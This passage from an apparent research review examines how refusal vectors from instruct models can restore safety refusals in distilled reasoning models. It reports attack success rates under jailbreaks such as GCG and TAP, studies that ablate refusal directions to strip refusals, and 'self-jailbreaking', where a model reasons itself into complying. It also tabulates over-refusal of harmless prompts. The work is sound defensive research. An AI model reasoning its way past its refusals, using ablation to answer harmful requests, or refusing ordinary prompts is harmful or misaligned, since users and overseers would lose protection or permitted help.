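However, Yin and colleagues describe no control in which they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. They warn that removing too many heads can make the text collapse, and a safety classifier would probably count broken text as safe, which would lower the ASR without restoring any refusals. They also report no false refusal rate for the altered models. The suppression heads might let the model answer harmless questions that sound alarming, in which case removing them would cause over-refusal.

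### Choosing safety data by the size of the drop

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to select examples for safety re-fine-tuning. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score $I'$ from the highest score during the CoT, $I$:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'.$$

They call this difference the misalignment score, and they trained on the examples where it was largest. They selected 700 examples this way from about 40,000 in WildJailbreak, a set of direct and disguised harmful requests. They compared the result with training on the full set, on examples chosen by keyword rules, and on examples chosen by another language model. Each table cell gives the 8B Llama distillation first and the 7B Qwen distillation second.

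| Training data | Examples | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Keyword rules | about 21,600 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Language model as judge | about 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
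| Largest drop | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the safety gain and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by about a point or less. Training on the full set lowered them by 2.0 and 2.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, all the differences were within two points.

The baselines do not include 700 examples chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the selection rule. A small random sample might have done nearly as well, since Zhao and colleagues removed refusals from instruct models with even fewer examples. Yin and colleagues' result fits the idea that training reconnects an existing refusal mechanism, but 700 examples could also teach a new habit of refusing.

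### The harm direction before and after distillation

The cliff study examines reasoning models on their own, but a transfer also requires the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts to be similar in both models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this by training a probe on each of four base models and applying it unchanged to the R1 distillation and to the developer's instruct model.

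The training prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on prompt types he had left out of its training. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The rotation is the angle between the difference-in-means directions of the base model and its successor.

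| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on R1 distillation | Distillation's own probe | Rotation, distillation | Rotation, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

Models in all four families still distinguished safe from unsafe prompts after distillation. The direction that separates the two classes rotated by an angle $\theta$ of 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probe, trained before distillation, still worked about as well. If rotation were the only source of loss and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$, or 82% to 86%, of the separation that the distilled model's own probe achieves. It kept 88% to 98%,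 perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

The rotation also seems largely unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. If a general change in the activation space caused the rotation, a map fitted on neutral prompts, as discussed above for transfers, might undo some of it.

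Tsatsos compared each successor with the base, not the instruct model with the distillation, but his angles put limits on that comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, rotations of 35.1° and 24.2° leave the two successors between 10.9° and 59.3° apart. If the two rotations were in unrelated directions, the cosine between the successors would be

$$\cos 35.1^\circ \times \cos 24.2^\circ \approx 0.75.$$

A vector 10 units long with a cosine of 0.75 would move the target model 7.5 units along the target's own direction and 6.6 units at right angles to it. These angles were measured after dividing each coordinate by its spread in the base model. In the raw coordinates, where an engineer would add the vector, the average cosines between base and distilled models were higher, at 0.88 to 0.98. But a few very large coordinates dominate the raw cosines, which for the mathematics model varied from 0.63 to 0.99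 between subsets of the data.

Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, without a chat template, so his direction is probably closer to a harmfulness vector than to a refusal vector. A refusal vector could have changed much more, particularly between sibling models.

The change may be much smaller in models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning instead of distillation. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had safety directions with cosine similarities of at least 0.999 to the base model's. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracks the refusal vector across the published training stages of an OLMo instruct model. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, including a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the vector stayed closely aligned with that of the final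 model. The base model had no direction whose removal affected refusals.

Other kinds of training change the harmfulness direction more. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning code models on harmful examples turned it by an average of 54.4° from the aligned model's direction. The probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. That study and Tsatsos's used different models and methods, so the angles are only loosely comparable.

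Training on reasoning about safety can also change which layers have a strong signal. Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the refusal vector relative to the activations at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 after ordinary fine-tuning or preference optimisation, but after training on safety reasoning it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. If ordinary distillation has a similar effect, the best layer in an instruct model may have no obvious counterpart in the reasoning model.

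### More than one refusal direction

A single transferred vector may also cover only part of what a reasoning model uses to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that one direction captures refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in chat models. Ablating it made the reasoning models answer more harmful requests but also noticeably damaged their general abilities.

A 2025 post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, tested removing several refusal directions at once from Qwen3 models. Its author sorted 1,271 harmful prompts from five datasets into 74 topics and used a language model to write matching harmless prompts. Computing a difference-in-means vector for each topic gave 12 usable directions, with cos ​similarities of around 0.3 between them. Stopping refusals in Qwen3-8B and 14B required removing several of these directions from the weights, not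 just one. Accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed little except in the 14B model, where the author suspects a numerical precision problem.

The evidence for several directions is weaker than the cosines make it look. The 1,271 prompts cover 74 topics, or about 17 per topic, and noise in such small samples makes the vectors look less alike. The vectors also capture topic as well as refusal, so one that contrasts making a bomb with making a website will partly represent explosives, however the model handles refusal. The post also has no instruct model for comparison, so the extra directions may come from model size or newer training methods rather than reasoning.

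Even if the 12 directions are real, a vector averaged over all of them would still have something in common with each. For $n$ directions of equal length with a pairwise cosine of $c$, the cosine between their average and any one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}},$$

which is 0.60 for $n = 12$ and $c = 0.3$. A vector computed from varied prompts would therefore push moderately towards refusal on every topic. A vector computed mostly from, say, cybersecurity prompts would do much less for the others.

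Failing to remove refusals with one direction is only weak evidence that one direction can't add them, since the Tulu vector worked better for addition than for ablation. An engineer transferring a vector should compute it from a wide range of harmful topics and report the ASR for each topic separately, because an average could hide that the vector restores refusals about weapons but not about fraud. If refusals remain too rare on some topics, the engineer could inject several vectors, but each would add its own sideways component and increase the risk of over-refusal.

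### What a successful probe leaves open

Probes can succeed on surface wording alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using last-token activations from the last layer, as Yin and colleagues did. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a word-counting classifier without access to the activations reached 84% to 100%, usually above 95%. The probes also often failed on new datasets. One for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 99.5% on prompts from the datasets used for training but classified only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as malicious.

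Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by replacing bombs with bread. The probe for the same Llama, trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, wrongly classified 79% of the rewritten requests as malicious. When they also paraphrased the requests, it classified 96% of them as harmless. The probe had mostly learned how AdvBench requests are worded. The probe in the cliff study has a similar weakness because it was also trained to distinguish AdvBench requests from ordinary chat.

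Tsatsos's base-model probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, which makes such shortcuts harder. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Anyone who uses a probe to decide when to steer would therefore need to reset the threshold for the reasoning model, or they would also steer on many harmless requests.

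OR-Bench also shows a difference between instruct and distilled models that is mostly absent on XSTest. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the instruct model had an AUC of 0.752, and one trained on the distilled model had an AUC of 0.713. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 0.815 and 0.724. The distilled models may still detect alarming requests but be less able to tell which ones are really harmful, and adding a refusal vector would not restore that ability.

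A probe may perform poorly even if the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, because a classifier trained on easy data may rely on keywords when the activations contain something better. Even when a probe performs well, only an intervention can show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Zhao and colleagues ran an intervention on instruct models that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They computed a new refusal vector in the fine-tuned models, and adding it to harmless instructions still produced high refusal rates, which shows that those models could still act on a refusal signal. The effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Tsatsos ran no such test on the R1 distillations.

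### Steering late or early

If the refusal signal lasts until the CoT closes, adding the vector there would spare the reasoning and only need to make up the loss at the end. If $z_{\text{plateau}}$ and $z_{\text{end}}$ are the probe's values of $w^{\top}h + b$ before and after the drop, the coefficient that closes the gap is

$$\alpha = \frac{z_{\text{plateau}} - z_{\text{end}}}{w^{\top}r},$$

provided that the vector $r$ comes from the layer that the probe reads. A drop in the refusal score from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, is a gap of about 4.4. In practice the engineer would inject the vector at an earlier layer and tune the coefficient.

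In the cliff study, Yin and colleagues cut the CoT short and forced the model to answer, which made the drop smaller and the model refuse more often. The content of the CoT therefore seems to cause at least part of the drop, even though the drop appears only at the end. This complicates the plan to add a vector at the closing tokens. The vector would have to counteract a CoT that may already contain a plan for complying, and each later token of the answer can attend to that CoT again.

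*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a more gradual loss in s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The model first notes that a request is harmful and then reasons its way to answering it. Its activations moved sentence by sentence away from perceived harmfulness and towards compliance. In a model like this, late steering would start after most of the harmfulness signal had gone.

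The results also seem to conflict for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score stays high until the end of the CoT, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for some prompts, the opening sentence of the CoT largely determines whether the model refuses. They saw the same pattern in the 7B Qwen distillation. Both findings can be true if the high score mainly reflects a harmful topic and the decision to comply occurs well before the end of the CoT.

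A better probe, trained on prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, could settle this. A researcher would sample many responses to each harmful prompt, keep the prompts that produced both outcomes, and train a probe at each stage of the CoT to predict whether the model refuses. Since both classes would contain the same prompts, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the topic. Success from the first sentence of the CoT would favour early steering, while success only near the end would make the case for late steering much stronger.

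## Experiments that move a vector between related models

At least one study has steered distilled reasoning models with refusal vectors from instruct models. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B with vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell by more than half in both models. Yang and colleagues did not measure how the vectors affected the models' reasoning or their responses to harmless requests.

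Neither source model is a parent of its target. The Llamas are siblings and the Qwens are more distant relatives, so the theory gave only weak grounds for expecting a transfer to work. (Yang and colleagues name the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point of the Qwen distillation, but DeepSeek's own list, which Tsatsos checked against the official model card, gives the base version.)

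### A direct test in two distilled models

Yang and colleagues first looked for the attention heads that produce refusals in each instruct model, rather than using the ordinary difference in means. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, so that a tutorial on making a bomb became a tutorial on building a model. They used up to 50 of these pairs to estimate how much each connection inside the network contributed to the choice between "Sure" and "I" as the first word of the reply. They kept the 200 highest-scoring heads, about a fifth of all the heads in the 8B Llama.

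They then ran harmful prompts through the instruct model with and without those heads. Let $\delta_l$ be the resulting change in the residual stream at layer $l$, averaged over tokens. Because the stream is a running sum, $\delta_l$ includes changes from all the earlier layers, and subtracting the previous layer's value isolates what layer $l$ adds:

$$u_l = \delta_l - \delta_{l-1}, \qquad v_l = -\frac{\bar{u}_l}{\lVert \bar{u}_l \rVert}.$$

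Here $\bar{u}_l$ is the average over the harmful prompts. The minus sign makes the vector point towards what the heads normally write. Yang and colleagues define $v_l$ through an optimisation problem, which has this solution if the vector must have length one. Each layer has its own refusal vector.

A practical reason to do this in the instruct model is that the distilled models open almost every response with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, so their first word can't serve as a marker of refusal. A weakness of the recipe is that its second step uses only harmful prompts. Switching off a fifth of a model's heads probably changes much more than refusal, and without harmless prompts the recipe can't subtract the other changes.

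The first test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Target model | ASR, unsteered | ASR, vector added | ASR, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45% | 21% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% | 27% | 87% |

The last column shows that subtracting the vector made the models answer more harmful requests. That should not have happened if adding the vector lowered the ASR merely by garbling the text. Yang and colleagues don't give the steering coefficient for this test, say which tokens they steered, or report results for a random vector for comparison.

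In the second test, Yang and colleagues injected the vectors only at the first generated token, at every layer. A small neural network for each layer set the coefficient by predicting, from the target's activation, how far the target's projection onto $v_l$ fell short of the instruct model's. This gated steering requires some training, although the networks are tiny compared with the model. They compared the injection with a much simpler intervention, forcing the model to begin its CoT with a phrase about safety. The requests came from StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts.

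| Intervention at the start of the CoT | ASR, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ASR, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.38% | 49.20% |
| Refusal vectors at the first token | 7.35% | 15.02% |
| "Safety" | 4.47% | 20.13% |
| "Safety first." | 3.51% | 25.88% |
| "Please think safety first." | 7.35% | 15.65% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 10.54% | 24.60% |

Adding a refusal vector from an instruct model at a single token removed most of the harmful answers, a better result than the models' sibling relationship suggested. However, the word "Safety" did better than the vectors in the Llama model, and in the Qwen model the vectors beat the best phrase by two prompts out of 313.

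The vectors and the phrases both disrupt the model's habit of starting with "Okay", which may explain part of the benefit. Injecting a random vector of the same length at the same token would show how much. In the first test, adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, which suggests that disruption is not the only cause, but that test used a different steering set-up.

### The likely cost of steering the first token

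Yang and colleagues did measure side effects for two other interventions at the same position. One is the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first." The other, SafeToken, is an artificial token placed right after the prompt. They trained only its embedding, using 1,000 safety examples. The false refusal rates below come from the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Target model | Intervention | ASR, StrongReject | False refusals, XSTest | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
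|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 37.3% | 5.2% | 75.2% | 40.0% |
| | Phrase | 10.5% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 33.3% |
| | SafeToken | 2.2% | 11.6% | 75.2% | 26.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 49.2% | 13.2% | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| | Phrase | 24.6% | 38.0% | 77.4% | 46.7% |
| | SafeToken | 4.8% | 37.2% | 82.0% | 53.3% |

False refusals at least doubled in every case. The effect on mathematics is less clear. The phrase lowered the Llama model's MATH500 score by almost eight points, but SafeToken did not lower it and raised the Qwen model's score. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0% to 26.7% is a difference of four problems.

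The refusal vectors probably won't avoid the rise in false refusals altogether, though this depends on the gate. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the projection onto the refusal vectors dropped at the first generated token on harmless prompts too. If the instruct model's projection doesn't drop in the same way, a gate that closes the gap between the two models will also push the distilled model toward refusing harmless prompts.

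### Does refusal collapse at the first token?

Yang and colleagues chose the first token because of a measurement. They projected each token's activations onto the vectors and averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l.$$

On harmful prompts, the distilled model's $S_t$ stayed fairly close to the instruct model's while the two models processed the prompt. At the first generated token, it fell sharply while the instruct model's stayed high. Yang and colleagues call this Onset Refusal Collapse. They measured it as the increase in the gap between the two models at that token, divided by the average size of the projections. This ratio was 189% for the 8B Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

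Part of this collapse may come from the models' different opening words. An instruct model's refusal usually starts with the token "I", while a distilled model's response usually starts with "Okay". The activations at that position encode the token just written, so they would differ even if both models had classified the request identically. The size of the collapse is also a poor predictor of how much the injection helps. The collapse was about nine times as large in the 8B Llama as in the 7B Qwen, but the injection removed 80% of the harmful answers in the Llama and 69% in the Qwen.

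The measurement also seems to contradict the refusal cliff, which rules out a collapse at the beginning of the CoT. The two findings are compatible if the cliff study's probe mostly detected the harmful topic. A failure at the start also fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' evidence on the opening sentence.

Whatever causes the drop, the interventions are evidence for steering early. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of SafeToken for the beginning of the prompt. With the token there, the ASR on StrongReject was 41.9% for the Llama model and 64.9% for the Qwen model, both higher than with no token. Because a trained token isn't a refusal vector, this result is evidence only about when to steer, not about whether refusal vectors transfer between models.

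### Writing the vector into the weights

The best-documented transfers of refusal vectors are to ordinary fine-tunes. Chhabra and colleagues developed SPECTRA, a method that takes the refusal vector of an aligned chat model and writes it into the weights of a model fine-tuned from that same chat model. They applied it to three public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat (medical, legal and financial) and two of Gemma-2-9B-it (medical and financial).

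The method edits matrices that write into the residual stream, at one layer. For such a matrix $W$, Chhabra and colleagues run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collect the inputs $X$ that reach the matrix. They apply a singular value decomposition to the outputs $WX$ and keep the $\rho$ strongest output directions as the columns of $U$. With $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ as the projection onto those directions, the edit is

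$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\widetilde{W}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = \Pi W,$$

where $r$ is the parent's refusal vector. SPECTRA's gated steering rule, introduced earlier, follows in one line. For an input $x$ with original output $h = Wx$,

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W x = h + \big(\alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi h\big)\, r.$$

The gate is therefore part of the weights, and the model needs no extra code when it runs.

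It helps to see what the edit does along the refusal direction. Projecting both sides onto $\hat{r}$ gives

$$\hat{r}^{\top}h' = \hat{r}^{\top}h + \alpha \lVert r \rVert^{2}\, \hat{r}^{\top}\Pi h.$$

If $\Pi$ keeps everything, the edit multiplies what the layer already writes along the refusal direction by $1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$. On prompts where the layer writes against refusal, the edit therefore strengthens that too. Replacing $r$ with $-r$ would change nothing, since the two minus signs cancel.

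The formula also shows that the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the length of $r$. In one experiment, Chhabra and colleagues used values of 0.015 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the MLP matrix. With a vector of length one, these values would strengthen the refusal signal by 1.5% at most, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects they report. With a vector of length 10, the attention matrix's contribution would grow 2.5-fold. The formula uses the symbol for the raw vector rather than the unit-length version they also define, but anyone repeating the work would first need to confirm which one they used.

 

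Chhabra and colleagues credit $\Pi$ with confining the edit to harmful inputs, but their settings make this doubtful. They built $\Pi$ from harmful prompts alone, and the directions most active on those may be just as active on harmless ones. $\Pi$ also keeps 2,096 or 3,096 of the 4,096 dimensions in the Llama models. Most of the selectivity probably comes from $r^{\top}$, because harmful prompts already project further onto the refusal vector.

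### The parent's vector against the native one

Before adding $\Pi$, Chhabra and colleagues tested which vector to inject, and where. They used the medical Llama, whose native vector comes from layer 13, while its parent's comes from layer 14. They attacked the model with adversarial decoding and GCG. In adversarial decoding, the attacker manipulates how the model samples its words, and here the attack also omitted the chat template. GCG searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to a request.

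| Vector injected | Layer | ASR, plain requests | ASR, adversarial decoding | ASR, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 18.4% | 31% |
| Parent's | 13 | 0% | 10.8% | 4% |
| Parent's | 14 | 1% | 11.6% | 20% |
| Native | 13 | 0% | 16.4% | 25% |
| Native | 14 | 1% | 18.6% | 27% |
| Native minus parent's | 13 | 3% | 13.6% | 4% |
| Native minus parent's | 14 | 1% | 14.4% | 18% |

The parent's vector at the target's layer cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the native vector at that layer reduced it only to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference to the gate. At the last token of the prompt, the coefficient for the parent's vector was much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the coefficient for the native vector was only slightly larger. They rule out signal loss from fine-tuning as the reason because the signal had weakened by a similar amount along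 both vectors.

Token position confounds this comparison, though. The parent's vector came from the last token of the template, and the native vector came from the fifth-to-last. A vector read at the last token may work better at that token, whichever model it comes from. Chhabra and colleagues computed a new difference-in-means direction to measure how well the classes separate, but they didn't steer with it. Using a native vector read at the last token would have made the comparison fairer.

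The subtraction rows are also puzzling. There is no obvious reason for the difference between two refusal vectors to be a refusal vector itself, yet injecting it at layer 13 matched the best GCG result. Some of the protection against GCG might come from any disturbance to that layer, which injecting a random direction would have tested. The table does support a more modest claim, that the parent's vector still works after fine-tuning and does at least as well as the native vector tested here.

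### Safety gains in five fine-tuned models

With $\Pi$ in place and settings tuned for each model, SPECTRA changed ASR as follows. GPTFuzz and TAP are automated attacks that rewrite the prompt, and the in-domain column covers harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Model | Plain | Adversarial decoding | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 0 → 0% | 18.4 → 9.6% | 31 → 6% | 8.8 → 0% | 22 → 0% | 28.8 → 11.6% |
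| Llama, law | 0 → 0% | 29.6 → 23.2% | 66 → 43% | 15 → 13% | 58 → 0% | 17.0 → 6.5% |
| Llama, finance | 0 → 0% | 29.0 → 29.0% | 62 → 47% | 7.8 → 7.8% | 28 → 0% | 8.5 → 7.1% |
| Gemma, medical | 1 → 0% | 9.4 → 5.6% | 36 → 0% | 68.6 → 7.0% | 36 → 0% | 20.0 → 5.4% |
| Gemma, finance | 21 → 0% | 49.2 → 16.0% | 66 → 1% | 64.7 → 0% | 8 → 10% | 71.8 → 7.0% |

Of these models, the financial Gemma is most like a distilled reasoning model because it had lost refusals. It answered 21% of plain harmful requests and 72% of harmful financial ones, and SPECTRA reduced these rates to 0% and 7% without any financial safety data. The Llama models still refused plain harmful requests, so they improved only against attacks and on harmful requests in their own fields. The financial Llama barely improved except against GCG and TAP.

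The financial Gemma's test scores also fell the most. It lost 5 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 3.5 on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), 2 on Winogrande (common sense) and 1.3 on FinanceBench. It gained half a point on ARC-Challenge, and its score on HellaSwag (also common sense) didn't change. In the other four models, scores on the five general tests changed by between −2.5 and +3.5 points. Scores on the general tests all come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so a two-point change would be about four questions.

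On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, the changes were larger and had no consistent direction. The share of instructions retained fell from 29.4% to 13.0% in the financial Gemma and rose from 10.1% to 23.5% in the medical one. None of these benchmarks requires the long derivations that people use reasoning models for.

### False refusals

Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca before and after steering, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the refusals. They compared SPECTRA with five alternatives: plain activation addition, CAST (which steers only when the prompt meets a condition), ROSI (which also edits the weights along a safety direction), Steer2Edit (which turns steering vectors into edits to individual components) and SafeMERGE (which merges selected layers with those of a safer model). The table gives the rise in the false refusal rate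 in percentage points.

| Model | Activation addition | CAST | Steer2Edit | SafeMERGE | ROSI | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, finance | 91.2 | 55.8 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma, medical | 88.9 | 65.9 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama, finance | 93.4 | 61.8 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama, law | 97.9 | 62.4 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama, medical | 98.5 | 63.8 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
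| Average | 94.0 | 61.9 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.2 |

An average rise of 94 points means that plain activation addition made the models refuse almost everything, which is what Arditi and colleagues used it to do. This rules out their full-strength recipe as a repair, though a smaller coefficient might still work. Chhabra and colleagues tuned SPECTRA for each model but describe no similar tuning for the alternatives, and they don't report how far the alternatives reduced the ASR. Any method can avoid false refusals by steering less, so a fair comparison would first set every method to the same ASR.

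Alpaca is also an easy test because few of its instructions sound dangerous. A gate that detects harmfulness should easily classify a request for three healthy habits as safe. Requests like those in XSTest are harder. The distilled models in Yang and colleagues' study already refused 5% to 13% of safe XSTest prompts before any intervention. The 0.2-point average is good evidence that SPECTRA leaves everyday requests alone, but weak evidence about how it affects borderline ones.

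### From fine-tunes to reasoning models

SPECTRA's results carry over only partly to distilled reasoning models. All five of its targets were derived directly from a chat model that refused well, and among the R1 distillations only the 70B Llama has such a parent. SPECTRA also depends on amplifying a refusal signal that the model already has. If Yang and colleagues are right, a distilled model keeps much of that signal while it reads the prompt but loses it at the first generated token. An edit to the weights would then have a strong effect while the model reads the prompt but a weak one at that first token, which seems to decide whether the model refuses.

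An edit to the weights also stays active during the CoT, so even a small coefficient could disturb a long calculation. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the source, would be the natural next model for testing SPECTRA, provided the test includes hard mathematics.

### A vector that stopped working after distillation

Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, report a failure in the same Llama pair that Yang and colleagues used. They studied cognitive biases, such as base-rate neglect, using 470 test items in 11 categories. Each item has a lure, the wrong answer that the bias makes tempting. They trained a linear probe on activations just before the answer, then added the probe's direction to the residual stream throughout generation.

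In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of lure answers on the three most vulnerable categories fell steadily from 69% at a coefficient of −5 to 31% at +5, and none of the outputs was incoherent. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same procedure at four candidate layers changed the share by at most 5 points, with no steady trend. A linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in the distilled model's activations.

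Liu and Sreedhar probably did not move a vector from one model to the other, although the title suggests they did. They describe one of the four layers as the distilled model's own "probe peak", which suggests that they trained a new probe there. If so, the vector that failed came from the distilled model itself, and the result is a warning about steering distilled models in general rather than specific evidence about vectors from another model.

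The coefficient may also have been too small. Liu and Sreedhar kept the vector at a fixed unit scale, which has less effect where activations are larger. The 5-point range came at layer 31, which is the last layer of this architecture if the count starts at zero, so no later layer could have acted on the vector. A further test on the final answer had no effect either, but the intervention in that test barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar leave open whether calibrated steering, or steering at several layers, would work.

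Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction from one mode of Qwen3-8B, thinking or non-thinking, did not carry over to the other, because switching the template changed the geometry at the end of the prompt too much. Sharing every weight is evidently not enough for a direction to transfer when the template differs. These experiments again concern biases, and Liu and Sreedhar treat the result as diagnostic, not as causal evidence.

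Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that, when added to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, makes the model backtrack, meaning that it stops and reconsiders an earlier step. This makes it unlikely that distillation changes a model's internal representations so much that vectors from the base model no longer work. However, distillation teaches backtracking, so the later layers can be expected to respond to this vector.

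The three experiments on R1-Distill-Llama-8B are compatible if the result depends on which behaviour is steered. A few words at the start of the chain of thought can lead to a refusal, so brief steering may be enough to produce one. A biased answer emerges over many steps, which gives the model more chances to correct for the steering. For refusal, the positive result from Yang and colleagues should count for more than the failure with biases.

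### Which source model to use

There is little evidence on how to choose the source of the vector. Maruyama and Pace compared sources from different stages of one model's training, but LessWrong's automated filter rejected their post under its rule against text written or edited with language models. The post is unreviewed, and its results need independent confirmation.

One study computed harmfulness vectors at layer 15 in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from early pretraining to the final Instruct model. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, with 1,000 training examples each, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. Vectors from six of the checkpoints were then used to steer the Instruct model, with coefficients between −2 and 2. The test questions were a mix of harmful and harmless ones, about 32% of which the model refused without steering. Vectors from late pretraining had modest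 effects in the expected direction, but those from any checkpoint after the start of post-training worked much better.

The geometry of the vectors was consistent with this, since those from the three post-training checkpoints were very similar to one another and the clearest change came between the base model and the first round of instruction training. If the pattern is real, a source with safety training would be a better choice than the shared base model, even though the base may be more closely related to the target. But Maruyama and Pace steered an Instruct model that already refused, and they did not try the Think version. The later layers of their target had already learned to respond to a refusal vector, which a distilled model's layers may not have learned to do.

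Chhabra and colleagues note that Chhabra and Khalili also used steering vectors to make compressed models safer in *Towards understanding and improving refusal in compressed models via mechanistic interpretability* (2025). Compression makes a model smaller by removing weights or storing them less precisely. Unlike distillation, it doesn't train the model to begin its answers in a new way, so a repair that works after compression could still fail after distillation.

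Experiments that remove refusals with transferred vectors give some further support for shared directions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* used a fitted map to move such vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that they worked both ways. However, it averaged only 15 samples at each steering strength. It also scored whether responses were harmless, because GPT-4.1 answered "no" whenever the experimenters asked it if the model had refused. Testing whether refusals have been restored needs a stricter measure, since a reasoning model could produce harmless nonsense without refusing.

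## Experiments that steer reasoning models with their own vectors

A refusal vector taken from an instruct model can fail to restore refusals in a reasoning model because the vector doesn't fit that model, or because no vector would make that model refuse. Experiments that use the reasoning model's own vectors rule out the first possibility. They also show how refusal behaves when the model writes a chain of thought before answering. Most of these experiments weaken refusals to find out what produces them, so their results apply only indirectly to restoring refusals.

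### How much the chain of thought decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and for their first experiment they added 500 more borderline ones because some models refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five CoTs per prompt and five answers per CoT. A judge model then scored each answer without seeing the CoT:

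$$s = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}.$$

The refusal term is 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1, so a refusal scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores close to 1.

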